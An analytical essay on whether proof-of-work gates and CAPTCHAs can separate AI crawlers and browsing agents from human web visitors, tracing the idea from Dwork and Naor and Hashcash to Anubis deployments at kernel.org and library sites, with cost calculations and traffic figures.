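# Can computational cost barriers tell autonomous AI agents from human web users?

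## What a cost barrier is asked to show

A cost gate makes a client, meaning any software that requests a page, use up some resource before a website serves the page. In proof of work, the client spends processor time on a computation that is slow to do but quick to check. A CAPTCHA, an automatic test meant to be easy for people and hard for software, takes a person's attention. Some newer gates charge money or use up tokens, the units of text that language models process and by which their operators measure cost.

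Website owners turned to cost barriers because they know very little about who is visiting. A request arrives with a network address and some technical details about the software that sent it, but the owner never finds out whether a person read the page or a program stored it. According to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), sites for years counted each network address as one user. Where that was not enough, they set a puzzle, assuming that a person would solve it and a program would not.

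AI agents challenge that assumption in a new way. A person can now ask a language model to open a browser, find a hotel and book a room, so the hotel's site gets a visit from software acting for a real customer. Whether a computational cost barrier can still separate people from machines in such cases depends on what the site's owner wants it to show, and owners have usually wanted it to show several things at once.

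### Four kinds of visitor

Most designers build their sites for a person with a browser, who looks at a few pages, sees the advertisements and sometimes buys something. This person mainly gives up time to visit.

A script is a program that follows fixed instructions, with no language model choosing its actions. Many scripts are harmless, such as one that checks every minute whether a site is up, but others open fake accounts or try stolen passwords. Once a script is written, running it again costs almost nothing. Xu and Li (2026) write in *Proof-of-Agentness* that, as a result, scripts fill a service's queues and storage with junk that users then have to sort through.

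A crawler fetches pages in bulk, for example to build a search index or to train an AI model. Search engines send readers to the sites they copy, but training crawlers mostly do not. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, report that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Their figures come from Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. Porcelli cites AI crawlers that send back as few as one visitor for hundreds of thousands of pages they fetch. Sites seem to be reacting. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), a compilation of Cloudflare's public data, shows that 36% of crawler requests received a client-error response in July 2026, up from 14% a year earlier. These errors include missing pages as well as refusals, so not all of the rise is blocking,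 but much of it probably is.

A browsing agent is software in which a language model operates a browser to carry out a user's request. In 2025, about 77% of agent traffic went to product and search pages, 8.8% to account pages and 2.3% to checkout, according to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). The data come from customers of HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection. A retailer may welcome these visits, but a newspaper that depends on advertising has less reason to, because the agent retrieves the article without anyone seeing the advertisements.

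The automated share of web traffic depends on what one counts. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), from another security company, puts it at just over 53% for 2025, up from 51% in 2024. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that automated clients made 57.5% of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in June 2026. But when TechnologyChecker counts every request on that network, including those for images, fonts and other files, the automated share for July to September 2026 is only 35.5%, up from 30.1% a year before. This gap is expected because a person's browser fetches dozens of extra files with each page, while many crawlers take just the text. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) attributes more than half of traffic to automation, which is true only of page requests.

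These numbers include search indexers and scrapers, which have been around for decades, as an engineer in IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026) points out, so none of them counts browsing agents alone. Another engineer there notes that a single question to a research agent can set off about twenty searches. HUMAN Security found that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year but still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, itself a part of automated traffic, in December 2025. That share is a year old and may have been too low even then, because agents that drive an ordinary browser can evade the filters used to count them. Agents seem to be a small, fast-growing and badly measured part of machine traffic, with crawlers and scripts making up most of it.

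### Three questions put to one gate

A site owner who puts a CAPTCHA on a sign-up page may want to know whether the client is a person, whether it is taking too much from the site, or who is responsible for it if something goes wrong. These are separate questions, though people tend to treat them as one question about bots.

Whether the client is a person matters most where the value comes from human attention. An advertiser pays for people to see an advertisement, and a poll is worthless if programs fill it in.

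Whether a client is taking too much depends on the service's capacity. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of a service that can handle 100 requests a second and receives 200. Its operator has to drop some of them, and could do so at random, which is unfair but works. The problem is the same whether the clients are people or bots, since fans waiting for concert tickets can overload a server just as a crawler can. Operators usually limit each network address to, say, ten requests a second, and set a higher limit for an address that seems to serve many people, such as a company network's. They have to guess how many people share an address, so they may set the limit too low or too high.

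Knowing who is responsible for a client matters for assigning blame, blocking and sometimes billing. Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which access to the web can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at a time. The open web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so a client that a site has blocked can come back under a new account. Logging in makes people accountable, but they lose their privacy. Combining anonymity with accountability would need shared rules and somebody to enforce them, and no widely used system yet provides both for the same visitor. A cryptographic signature on a request can at least establish which company operates an agent, whereas a solved puzzle shows only that somebody spent resources to get the solution.

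Cloudflare points out that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". A search crawler may download a great deal, but its operator is known and many sites welcome it. A worker hired to open fake accounts is human but unwanted. A perfect CAPTCHA would block the crawler and admit the worker. Cloudflare sells bot management tools, so it has an interest in replacing the distinction between bots and humans with a subtler one, but both examples hold regardless.

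### When a cost keeps a client out

The economics are simple enough to write down. Let *c* be what it costs a client to clear the gate, and *v* what the client gains by getting in. A client that weighs the two will clear the gate when *c* is below *v* and leave when it is above. The gate therefore separates people from machines only if two conditions hold together:

- for people, *c* < *v*;
- for machines, *c* > *v*.

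A designer can try to meet them in two ways. One is to choose a task for which *c* is low for a person and high for software, as CAPTCHAs are meant to do. The other is to impose roughly the same cost on everyone and rely on a difference in *v*, because a reader gains a good deal from the one page they came for, while a crawler gains very little from each of a million pages. Proof of work, in which the client typically searches by trial and error for a number that satisfies a mathematical test, depends mainly on the difference in *v*.

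Few sites, however, impose the cost on every request. A client that passes the barrier usually receives a token or cookie that stays valid for some number of requests, *k*. The cost per request is then *c*/*k*, and this is the amount to compare with the value of a single request. The outcome in many real cases therefore depends on *k*.

In an invented example, an article is worth 10 cents to a reader, and the gate makes them wait two seconds. At 18 dollars an hour, two seconds of their time is worth one cent, so they wait. Each page is worth 0.05 cents to a crawler's operator, and the computation costs 0.2 cents. If every page needs a new pass, the operator would pay four times what each page is worth, so they don't crawl the site.

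If one pass covers 1,000 pages, the crawler's cost falls to 0.0002 cents a page, 250 times less than the page is worth to it, so it comes in. Any pass good for more than four pages would have been enough. To push the crawler's cost back up to 0.05 cents a page, the site would have to require 250 times as much computation for each pass. If the reader's wait grows in step, two seconds become 500, over eight minutes, or $2.50 of their time for a 10-cent article. Readers also benefit from a long-lived pass, but someone who reads five articles divides the cost by only five, while the crawler that the site wanted to deter divides it by a thousand.

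Sites use passes because requiring every visitor to complete the computation on every page would make readers wait two seconds at each click.

Two refinements will matter for CAPTCHAs. First, a machine's operator also pays for failed attempts. If the machine's pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is one in four, each pass takes four attempts on average and costs four times as much as a single attempt. A low pass rate therefore raises the cost of entry but doesn't prevent it. Second, *v* varies enormously among machines. Someone who can resell a concert ticket at a profit of fifty dollars will accept any cost that an ordinary fan would tolerate. Cost barriers therefore work best against bulk activity in which each request is worth very little, and do far less where a single success is valuable, as with a ticket or a stolen account.

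### Separation and throttling

Separation means admitting people and refusing machines. Throttling means limiting how much any client, human or machine, can take by requiring computation for each request. Arguments about cost barriers often switch between the two.

If the same crawler values each page at one cent, it will still crawl the site when every page requires a new pass, because each pass costs it only 0.2 cents. Separation has then failed. But a million pages will cost the crawler $2,000, while a person reading ten pages waits twenty seconds in all. The crawler's owner therefore has a reason to skip unchanged pages and visit less often. This is throttling, and it works here even though the site cannot tell the crawler from the reader. A longer pass weakens throttling in the same proportion as before. If one pass covers 1,000 pages, the million pages cost only $2.

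Some gates are meant only to throttle clients. With client puzzles, as Xu and Li explain, a server sets a proof-of-work task and commits connection resources only after verifying the client's solution. The purpose is to stop an attacker from exhausting the server by opening connections without doing any work, so it doesn't matter whether the client is a person.

A barrier can also separate people from agents without throttling the agents. A CAPTCHA that only people could solve would separate them perfectly, but it might throttle nothing if a person solved it once and then let a script use the pass for the rest of the day. The pass records that somebody solved the CAPTCHA but doesn't show who or what uses it afterward.

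Showing that a gate throttles traffic takes different evidence from showing that it separates people from software. If a site's load falls after its owner installs a gate, the owner learns that some clients left or slowed down, but not whether the remaining clients are people. An experiment in which software solves a CAPTCHA is evidence against separation, but judging whether the gate throttles traffic also requires knowing what the solution cost.

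### When a person sends the agent

Unlike the crawler in the example, a browsing agent that fetches one article for one user is hardly affected by throttling or the length of the pass. The article is still worth 10 cents to the user, who would otherwise have opened it themselves. The computation still costs 0.2 cents, and the model's tokens add another cent or two, so the total is far below the article's value.

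This rules out one of the two ways to separate agents from people. A gate that charges everyone the same keeps crawlers out because each page is worth so little to them, but a page is worth the same whether a person visits it or sends an agent. The other way is the CAPTCHA's, which is to set a task that costs software more than 10 cents and a person less. It works only as long as there are things that people can do easily and models can't.

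The question is also harder to pose when the client is software acting for a person. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an AI assistant that books concert tickets and a user who books them by hand. Porcelli wants sites to check that a person vouches for the client, and would let that person delegate to a program within their own quota of visits, so that only programs with nobody behind them are excluded. Xu and Li argue that services built for agents should instead exclude plain scripts, by testing for evidence that a language model is taking part. Behaviour does not settle the matter either. HUMAN Security observes that a client that moves quickly through a catalogue and checks out may be somebody's shopping assistant or a fraud operation.

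Publishers have a fair objection to treating the agent as equivalent to its user. Many AI clients collect the text without displaying the page, so nobody sees the advertisements. The publisher also cannot tell whether the text will end up in one private summary or in the training data of a model with a million users. These are real losses of payment and of control over reuse, but a person who blocks advertisements and copies out the article causes some of them too. Shops have the opposite worry. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook whom Osmonbekov interviewed, expects that no business owner will want to cut themselves off from a new class of customer.

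If sites lose the ability to manage these clients, Cloudflare expects many sites to require an account before showing any content. Those sites would then know who is responsible for each visit, and nobody could read them anonymously.

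## How proof of work charges for a request

Proof of work began as a way to deter junk email. Sending an email cost almost nothing, and sending it to a thousand people cost little more. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that the sender's computer do a short computation for each message and recipient, and that the recipient's mail program discard any message without the right result. Somebody who writes ten letters a day would hardly notice the computation, but somebody who sends a million advertisements would run out of processor time. Dwork and Naor did not want to charge money because a note between friends might then cost as much as a postage stamp.

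They called the computation a pricing function and set three conditions for it:

- It takes a moderate amount of work, seconds rather than years.
- Doing it many times costs about as much each time as doing it once, so there is no bulk discount.
- Checking a result is easy.

In one example, a computer needs 10 seconds to find a result and a hundredth of a second to check it. When a website issues long-lived passes, a client that makes many requests does less work for each one.

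Dwork and Naor also planned exemptions. A central authority would hold a secret shortcut for the computation and, for a fee, use it on behalf of approved bulk senders, such as a shop announcing a product. Recipients could also list friends and relatives whose mail they would accept without any computation, so the burden would fall mainly on strangers.

### From email to overloaded servers

Adam Back had not seen that paper when he proposed Hashcash in May 1997. Back (2002) says in *Hashcash* that he meant it to limit abuse of free services such as email and anonymous remailers, which forward messages without revealing who sent them. Hashcash uses a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits that nobody can predict without computing it. The sender searches for a number that, combined with the recipient's address and the date, gives a hash beginning with a set number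 of zeros. Hashcash has no central authority and no secret shortcut, and anyone can check the result.

In 1999 Ari Juels and John Brainard of RSA Laboratories applied the idea to servers. To open an ordinary internet connection, a client sends a first message, the server sets aside some memory and replies, and the client confirms. An attacker can send thousands of first messages and confirm none of them, until the server has no memory left for anyone else. This kind of attack hit the internet provider Panix in September 1996.

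Juels and Brainard, in their slides for *Client Puzzles*, compare the attacker to a saboteur who books every table in a restaurant under false names. Suppose the restaurant has 40 tables, takes bookings at most a day ahead, and requires callers to solve an hour-long puzzle for each booking. A diner can manage one puzzle. A saboteur can solve only 24 in a day, which leaves 16 tables free, but two saboteurs could book all 40.

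Their RSA Security patent, *Cryptographic countermeasures against connection depletion attacks*, gives a general formula for this. If the attacker computes *g* steps a second, a puzzle takes *X* steps, and a puzzle and the resulting connection last *T* seconds in total, the attacker can hold about *Tg*/*X* connections at once. A server with more spare connections than that can still serve other clients. The server sets puzzles only when connections start to run out, and makes them harder as the attack grows. The patent assumes that the attacker cannot swamp the network by sheer volume, because puzzles would not prevent that.

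Juels and Brainard thought the method was best suited to companies' internal networks, because clients needed special software to solve the puzzles. Browsers can now run such software as part of a web page. Puzzles are also still proposed for their original purpose, defence against overload. *Client Puzzles* (2024), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, would add them to TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts web connections.

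All three designs were meant to throttle use, not to detect humans. In each, a computer does the same work whether or not somebody is sitting in front of it. Dwork and Naor wanted to "restrain, but not prohibit" use of a resource, and Juels and Brainard counted it as an advantage that clients could stay anonymous.

### One puzzle, step by step

A website's version usually follows the form of Hashcash in which the server starts the exchange:

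1. The server generates a random value, the challenge, and sends it to the client with a difficulty *d*.
2. The client joins a number to the challenge, starting with 0, and computes the hash of the two together.
3. If the first *d* bits of the hash are all zero, the client stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next number and tries again.
4. The client sends back the number that worked. The server joins it to the challenge, computes one hash and looks at the first *d* bits.
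5. The server also checks that it issued this challenge, that the challenge has not expired and that nobody has used it before. Then it serves the page or issues a pass.

The random value stops clients from doing the work in advance. Without it, Back points out, an attacker could spend a year computing solutions that all become valid on the same day, then overload the server with them. To prevent reuse, the server keeps a list of used solutions. It can delete the entries for expired challenges, which keeps the list short.

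In Juels and Brainard's design, the server stores nothing until the client has done the work. It derives each puzzle from a secret, the time and the client's request. The client returns the time and the request with its solution, and the server uses its secret to recompute the puzzle. If the server stored every puzzle it issued, an attacker could fill its memory by requesting puzzles, which is the attack the design is meant to stop.

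### Why *d* zero bits take 2ᵈ hashes

Each bit of a good hash is as likely to be 0 as 1, whatever the other bits are. The chance that the first bit is 0 is 1/2, that the first two are 0 is 1/4, and that the first *d* are 0 is *p* = 1/2ᵈ. Since no attempt helps predict the next, a client can't do much better than trying one input after another, as Cook (2018) writes in *What is proof-of-work?*

Let *E* be the average number of attempts. The client always makes one attempt. With probability 1 − *p* that attempt fails, and the client is then exactly where it started, with *E* more attempts to expect. So

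*E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*,

which gives *pE* = 1 and *E* = 1/*p* = 2ᵈ. Each extra bit doubles the client's average work, while the server still computes one hash.

The number of hashes needed to solve a puzzle varies by chance. The chance of needing more than *t* times the average is about e⁻ᵗ, so 37% of clients wait longer than the average and 5% wait more than three times as long. Juels and Brainard found that replacing one large puzzle with several small ones evens out the waits. Sixteen 12-bit puzzles take 65,536 hashes on average, the same as one 16-bit puzzle, but the typical spread around that average is only a quarter as large. However, the server has to check sixteen hashes instead of one.

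### The same puzzle on slow and fast hardware

At *d* = 16 a client needs 65,536 hashes on average, and at *d* = 20 it needs 1,048,576. The time this takes depends on the client's speed. In April 2025, Ralph (2025) reported on an Arch Linux mailing list that a browser computing only 2,800 hashes a second took 40 seconds to get into the Arch Linux wiki. The wiki was using Anubis, a proof-of-work gate against AI crawlers, at a setting equal to 16 bits. The average wait at that speed and setting is 23 seconds, and about 18% of attempts would take at least 40 seconds.

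The table compares that browser with a laptop assumed to compute a million hashes a second and a top gaming graphics card that computes about 27 billion.

| Client | Hashes a second | Average wait, *d* = 16 | Average wait, *d* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow browser | 2,800 | 23 seconds | 6 minutes 14 seconds |
| Laptop (assumed) | 1 million | 0.07 seconds | 1 second |
| Gaming graphics card | 27 billion | 2.4 microseconds | 39 microseconds |

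Raising the difficulty from 16 to 20 bits makes every wait sixteen times as long. This adds almost six minutes for the slow browser and 37 millionths of a second for the graphics card. A puzzle that took the card one second would take the browser about 112 days.

The card in the table is a consumer product. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that the chips AI companies buy are slower at this kind of work, with a gaming card beating two data-centre chips in hashing tests. The gap between users' hardware and abusers' hardware was already a familiar complaint about proof of work for email. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?* pointed out in 2009 that honest senders were often on smartphones, while spammers had compromised servers and could use graphics cards.

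### Puzzles that depend on memory

The security researchers Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, estimated that a computation lasting 10 seconds on a desktop computer could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a handheld organiser. One response to such differences was the memory-bound puzzle, because the time needed to fetch data from main memory varies much less between computers. The client has to read from unpredictable places in a table too large for the processor's small, fast cache, so even a fast processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

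*On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, 2003) presents a puzzle that took only about four times as long on a 233 MHz set-top box as on a 3.06 GHz workstation, although the workstation's clock was 13 times as fast.

Website gates have begun to use puzzles that need a lot of memory. Iaso announced in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* (September 2026) that site owners could choose a puzzle based on one such hash function, Argon2id. dnsdoh.art (2026), a small website, timed one Argon2id computation with 32 MiB of memory at 154.6 milliseconds in browser code and 72.6 milliseconds in ordinary compiled code. Software that runs outside a browser is therefore only about twice as fast on the same machine.

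However, the server has to run the same slow function once to check each answer. At 72.6 milliseconds a check, 100 answers a second would keep more than seven processor cores busy, and an attacker could send wrong answers to use up that time. Checking an ordinary hash takes a tiny fraction of a millisecond. A memory-bound puzzle thus gives up some ease of checking, the third property Dwork and Naor wanted, to make the burden on users fairer.

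### Can the price stop spam?

Laurie and Clayton calculated how much computation each email would have to require to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that a spammer's machine cost at most a dollar a day, including hardware, electricity and connection. At the going rate of 0.005 cents an email, the spammer would cover that cost by sending 20,000 emails a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so requiring 4.3 seconds of computation per email would limit the machine to about that many emails and remove the profit.

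But spammers could raise their prices. They had once charged 0.1 cents an email, and Laurie and Clayton argued that many advertisers could still afford that. About one spam email in 33,000 led to a sale, so each sale would cost the advertiser $33, less than the $50 a mortgage lead was worth. If a spammer's machine has to earn two dollars a day, one for its running costs and one towards the spammer's wages, it needs to send only 2,000 emails a day at 0.1 cents each. To limit it to that number, the proof of work for each email must take 43.2 seconds.

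The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so it would seem able to send 33 times as many as it needed to. But spammers would buy fast machines, which solved even memory-bound puzzles four times as fast as slow ones, so the margin falls to about 8 times.

Spammers could also hijack other people's computers, which was cheaper because the owners paid for the hardware and electricity. The only limit on a hijacked machine was the number of seconds in a day. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million such machines, a plausible number when one virus had recently infected between half a million and a million. Reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, so the proof of work for each email would have to take 346 seconds.

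They then compared these limits with a weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider.

| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Work per email | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Margin over the average sender | about 8 | about 4 |
| Legitimate senders over the limit, by day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
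| Legitimate senders over the limit, by hour | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are higher because people write emails in bursts, often soon after switching on the computer, while a spammer's machine runs all night. These figures probably overstate the harm, since a computer left on could work through a queue of outgoing mail, and many of the 13% would have their mail delayed rather than stopped. But a six-minute delay for each message is serious, and the daily figures don't depend on bursts.

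The target of 1% is also strict. Commercial filters had already reduced spam to about 6% of legitimate email, and on the same assumptions, matching that level would take only 58 seconds of work per message. But nobody would rebuild the email system to get what filters already provided. I find the argument convincing for the scheme it considers, in which every email requires the same amount of work. In *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, a mailing-list discussion from 2018, Clayton restated the argument and added that spammers could afford to buy computers anyway, so the work requirement would stop only spam with low profit margins.

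Back objected that people could do the work for a first contact only and then write to each other freely. In *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004), Laurie answered that this might well change the calculations but would bring many complications, and that the paper was meant to test proof of work by itself. Dwork and Naor's original 1992 proposal also exempted a list of correspondents, so Laurie and Clayton's figures are stronger evidence against a uniform work requirement than against that proposal.

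### Letting the price follow the sender

In *Proof of Work can Work* (2006), Debin Liu and Jean Camp accepted that requiring the same amount of work from every sender fails, and proposed basing the amount on the sender's record. They had good reason to distrust newcomers, because about 30% of email came from network addresses that mail servers had not encountered before, and more than 95% of that email was spam or otherwise malicious.

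In the simpler of Liu and Camp's two models, a new address must compute for 350 seconds to send each of its first 14 emails. If a filter flags none of them as spam, the requirement drops to 10 seconds per email. Whenever the filter flags an email, the requirement returns to 350 seconds for the next 14. In a simulation that assumed the filter catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email, spammers had to compute for about 349 seconds per email and honest senders for about 52.

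If the filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email, the chance that it has flagged at least one of an honest sender's last 14 emails is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%. A flagged sender must compute for 350 seconds instead of 10, so honest senders average 0.13 × 350 + 0.87 × 10, or about 55 seconds, which is close to the simulated figure. Most of that time comes from false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate email, honest senders would average about 184 seconds. Missed spam matters much less. Even if the filter caught only one spam email in ten, spammers would still average about 272 seconds.

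Liu and Camp's other model, in which the required computing time changes gradually, is less convincing. They report that honest senders would spend an average of 13 seconds on their first 525 emails. That seems to be a mistake, because the model's minimum is 50 seconds, a figure they took from the first version of Laurie and Clayton's paper.

John Levine, who writes about email, replied in CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* that spammers could adapt by looking up which hijacked machines had good reputations and sending from those. According to Levine, Dwork had agreed that hijacked machines made proof of work unusable against spam.

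Under Liu and Camp's own assumptions, Levine's tactic gains spammers little. A machine with a good record sends about one spam email with the easier proof of work before the filter flags it, and after that it can send about 250 a day, which is Laurie and Clayton's limit. This assumes the filter reports spam at once. If reports took an hour, each machine could send 360 emails at 10 seconds apiece, and a million machines would send 360 million, more than the target of 250 million for the whole day. Even with instant reports, spammers with ten million machines would send ten times the target.

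The owner of a hijacked computer would also face delays. In the comments under Levine's article, Matthew Elvey pointed out that a grandmother whose computer had sent spam could still write to people, though each new correspondent would take her about six minutes. Levine replied that she would call to complain.

Levine's more basic question was why anyone should use puzzles if the system needs filters and reputations anyway. Liu and Camp give a reasonable answer, which is that existing filters discarded legitimate email they had wrongly flagged, whereas a harder puzzle takes the sender some minutes of computation. But in this scheme the filter and the sender's record distinguish spammers from honest senders, and the puzzle only sets the penalty. A website could vary its puzzle difficulty in the same way if it could recognise returning clients, but its visitors would then lose some of the anonymity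 that Juels and Brainard wanted to protect.

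## Proof of work against AI crawlers

Email systems never adopted proof of work, but websites began using it in 2025. Code hosts, wikis and libraries started requiring visitors' browsers to solve a puzzle before loading a page, because crawlers were requesting more pages than small servers could handle.

The library catalogue of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill started shutting out students and staff on 2 December 2024 (Panitch, 2025, *Library IT vs. the AI bots*). Casden, Romani and colleagues (2025) describe several days of disruption in a row at the same libraries. At Duke University Libraries, people normally send the book catalogue about one request a second, but it was receiving more than 40 when it stopped working.

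The GLAM-E Lab at New York University sent a survey to mailing lists for galleries, libraries, archives and museums. Of the 43 institutions that replied, 39 had seen their traffic rise, and 27 of those blamed bots collecting AI training data, according to the extract in infoDOCKET (2025). Institutions with a bot problem were presumably more likely to reply, so the share among all institutions is probably lower.

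Crawlers burden code hosts most because these sites build so many pages on demand. The public home of the Linux source code, git.kernel.org, hosts 922 copies of Linux's history for developers working on their own versions, and that history contains about 1.48 million recorded changes, called commits (Ryabitsev, 2026, *Creepy crawlies*). Every commit has a web page in every copy, so a crawler can request more than a billion pages that show the same 1.48 million commits. Anyone can download the whole history in one operation, but the crawlers read it page by page. Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026), in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, report a similar problem at Codeberg, a non-profit code host, where crawlers request every filtered list of issues and every past state of every file, which triggers heavy database queries.

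Ryabitsev first blocked crawlers by their user agents. When they began to pose as ordinary browsers, kernel.org blocked their IP addresses, and then the entire networks of hosting companies. The crawlers moved to millions of home and mobile connections, including those of televisions with apps that relay other people's traffic. They made four or five requests from each address and never used it again. Magnus Viernickel, who maintains the code host of the Haskell programming language, found 1.4 million addresses used by one crawler in about a day of logs in August 2026.

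A limit of ten requests a second per address does not stop a crawler that makes only five requests from each address. A participant in *scraperbot protection*, a 2025 discussion at the software host Sourceware, pointed out that blocking the addresses also shuts out the households that use them. A proof-of-work puzzle lets the server make a client do computation without having to recognise it.

### What Anubis asks of a browser

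Many of these sites chose Anubis. Its developer, Xe Iaso, wrote the first version in an afternoon after Amazon's crawler overwhelmed Iaso's code server, according to an interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). People downloaded Anubis nearly 200,000 times within about six months of its release in January 2025, and Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* lists UNESCO and the desktop project GNOME among its users.

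Anubis filters requests before they reach a website. Iaso's *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* describes the original rule, under which a client whose User-Agent header contains "Mozilla" must solve a puzzle unless it already holds a valid pass. Nearly every browser sends that word, and so does nearly every crawler that poses as one. Clients that use another name go through unless the site blocks them by name. Viernickel's crawler used another name, and banning it cut the load drastically.

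A challenged client receives a page with a JavaScript program that solves a Hashcash-style puzzle. Anubis measures difficulty by the number of leading zeros in the hash, counted in hexadecimal digits of four bits each. Difficulty 4 therefore requires 16 zero bits, or 65,536 hashes on average, and each additional level multiplies the work by 16. The browser returns its answer, and the server issues a signed cookie that lets it through for a week. The server occasionally rechecks the original answer for a returning cookie chosen at random.

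Later versions of Anubis, which Iaso publishes under the name Techaro, also score each request for suspicious traits. Techaro's *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers* lists settings that give a moderately suspicious client difficulty 2, which takes only 256 hashes on average, and a highly suspicious one difficulty 4.

Visitors see the heading "Making sure you're not a bot!", but the explanation below it, for example on the site of the publisher AK Press, describes throttling rather than telling bots from humans. The same text calls the puzzle a placeholder until Anubis can recognise automated browsers by their technical traits. Iaso wrote at the outset that Anubis admits any crawler that solves the puzzle, because by then the crawler is in effect a browser.

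### Six minutes for every site

In August 2025, Anubis blocked the security researcher Tavis Ormandy from the Linux mailing-list archive because he was not using a desktop browser. In an article also titled *Anubis*, he then calculated what passing its check would cost a crawler.

Nobody knew how many sites used Anubis, so he assumed that each of the 11,508 people who had starred the project on GitHub ran one protected site. Getting one pass for each site at difficulty 4 takes 11,508 × 65,536 hashes, or about 754 million. A small cloud machine that Google offers for free computed about 2.1 million hashes a second, so it would need about six minutes to get all the passes, which would last a week.

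Ormandy estimated the cost at approximately nothing. At an assumed but plausible price of one cent per core-hour, six minutes of processor time cost a tenth of a cent. GitHub stars are a poor measure of the number of websites, but even with a hundred times as many sites, the weekly cost would be ten cents.

The calculation assumes that the crawler reuses each pass for the whole week, no matter how many pages it fetches, which makes the cost per page as low as the gate allows.

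### Crawlers that throw their passes away

Defenders of Anubis answer that many crawlers don't keep their passes. In the Open Source Security interview, Iaso says that crawlers running an automated copy of Chrome don't save cookies, so they face a new puzzle on every page. A crawler that changes its address after four or five requests may also have to solve another puzzle, because Ryabitsev describes the puzzle on kernel.org as including the client's address.

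Discarding a pass means repeating the proof of work, but it helps a crawler hide. A site can link all the requests made with one pass and limit them as one client. Without a pass, the crawler looks like a stream of new visitors with home connections and ordinary browsers, which Iaso points out is the kind of visitor that businesses want. A crawler facing a proof-of-work gate must therefore choose between saving computation and staying hidden. That seems to be the best argument for the gate, provided that staying hidden takes enough computation to matter.

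The table shows this for a crawler that solves a new puzzle for each of a million pages, at Ormandy's speed and one cent per core-hour. The typical browser computes half a million hashes a second, a rough figure from Zakaria's *Who does Anubis actually stop?*. The slow browser is the one that took 40 seconds to open the Arch Linux wiki.

| Difficulty | Average hashes | Typical browser's wait | Slow browser's wait | Crawler's bill for a million pages |
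|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.13 seconds | 23 seconds | 9 cents |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 2 seconds | 6 minutes 14 seconds | $1.39 |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 34 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes | $22 |

Ormandy's assumption therefore matters less than it first seems. Without it, the proof-of-work bill for a million-page site is a million times as high, but still only nine cents. Hashing in the browser would roughly quadruple that.

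git.kernel.org offers a real case. It receives about 6 million requests a day for commit pages, and a third of them, some 2 million, get past difficulty 5. If each of those needed its own solution, the crawlers would together spend about $3 a day on hashing, or $12 if they did it in browsers. At Ormandy's speed, that is about 12 processor cores running without a break. The site's own servers keep 14 to 16 of their 90 cores busy building the pages. So even when crawlers pay for every page, they spend less processor time on the puzzle than the site spends on serving them.

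The crawlers' operators may not pay even that cost. Ryabitsev wondered whether hijacked televisions were doing the hashing, then accepted that the crawlers might send the work to central servers. Jonathan Corbet, of the Linux news site LWN, wrote that people who run scrapers on other people's computers have little reason to care how much processor time they use. Laurie and Clayton had made the same point about spammers with hijacked machines.

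### What happened to the load

Operators who installed Anubis saw large effects at first. In March 2025, GNOME's administrator Bart Piotrowski found that 2,690 of 84,056 requests, or 3.2%, passed its challenge, according to Slashdot. Some of the failed requests presumably came from people who gave up or had JavaScript turned off, so the failure rate somewhat overstates the share of bots.

Traffic to Journal.fi and Edition.fi, two publishing platforms, fell by 60 to 70% over a few months. Their operator wrote in the forum thread *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB* that it had received no reports of blocked visitors. Some may still have been blocked, because a reader who cannot open a page may go elsewhere without reporting it. The drop also caused an unexpected problem for journals, which use visitor numbers in funding applications. Those behind Anubis now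 have to explain why their numbers fell.

Duke University Libraries began rolling out Anubis in June 2025 and noticed that their sites responded much faster, though they give no figure. In *My responses to The Register*, Iaso describes a project whose server load fell so abruptly that its administrators thought they had taken the site offline, and a customer whose power bill dropped. These are a developer's anecdotes about successful customers, but they are consistent with what the operators report.

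Ryabitsev provides the longest record. When kernel.org installed Anubis at difficulty 4, the bots left at once, but they returned a few months later and solved the puzzles. Raising the difficulty to 5 kept them out for a few more months, until they solved those puzzles too. By August 2026, Anubis still stopped 66% of requests for commits, and 33% got through.

Ryabitsev estimates, on generous assumptions, that legitimate requests make up only about 2% of the site's traffic. If the same share holds for commit pages, bots make about 94% of the requests that pass, even if every legitimate request gets through. Anubis still reduces the load at kernel.org by two thirds, but solving its puzzle is now a poor sign that a client is a person.

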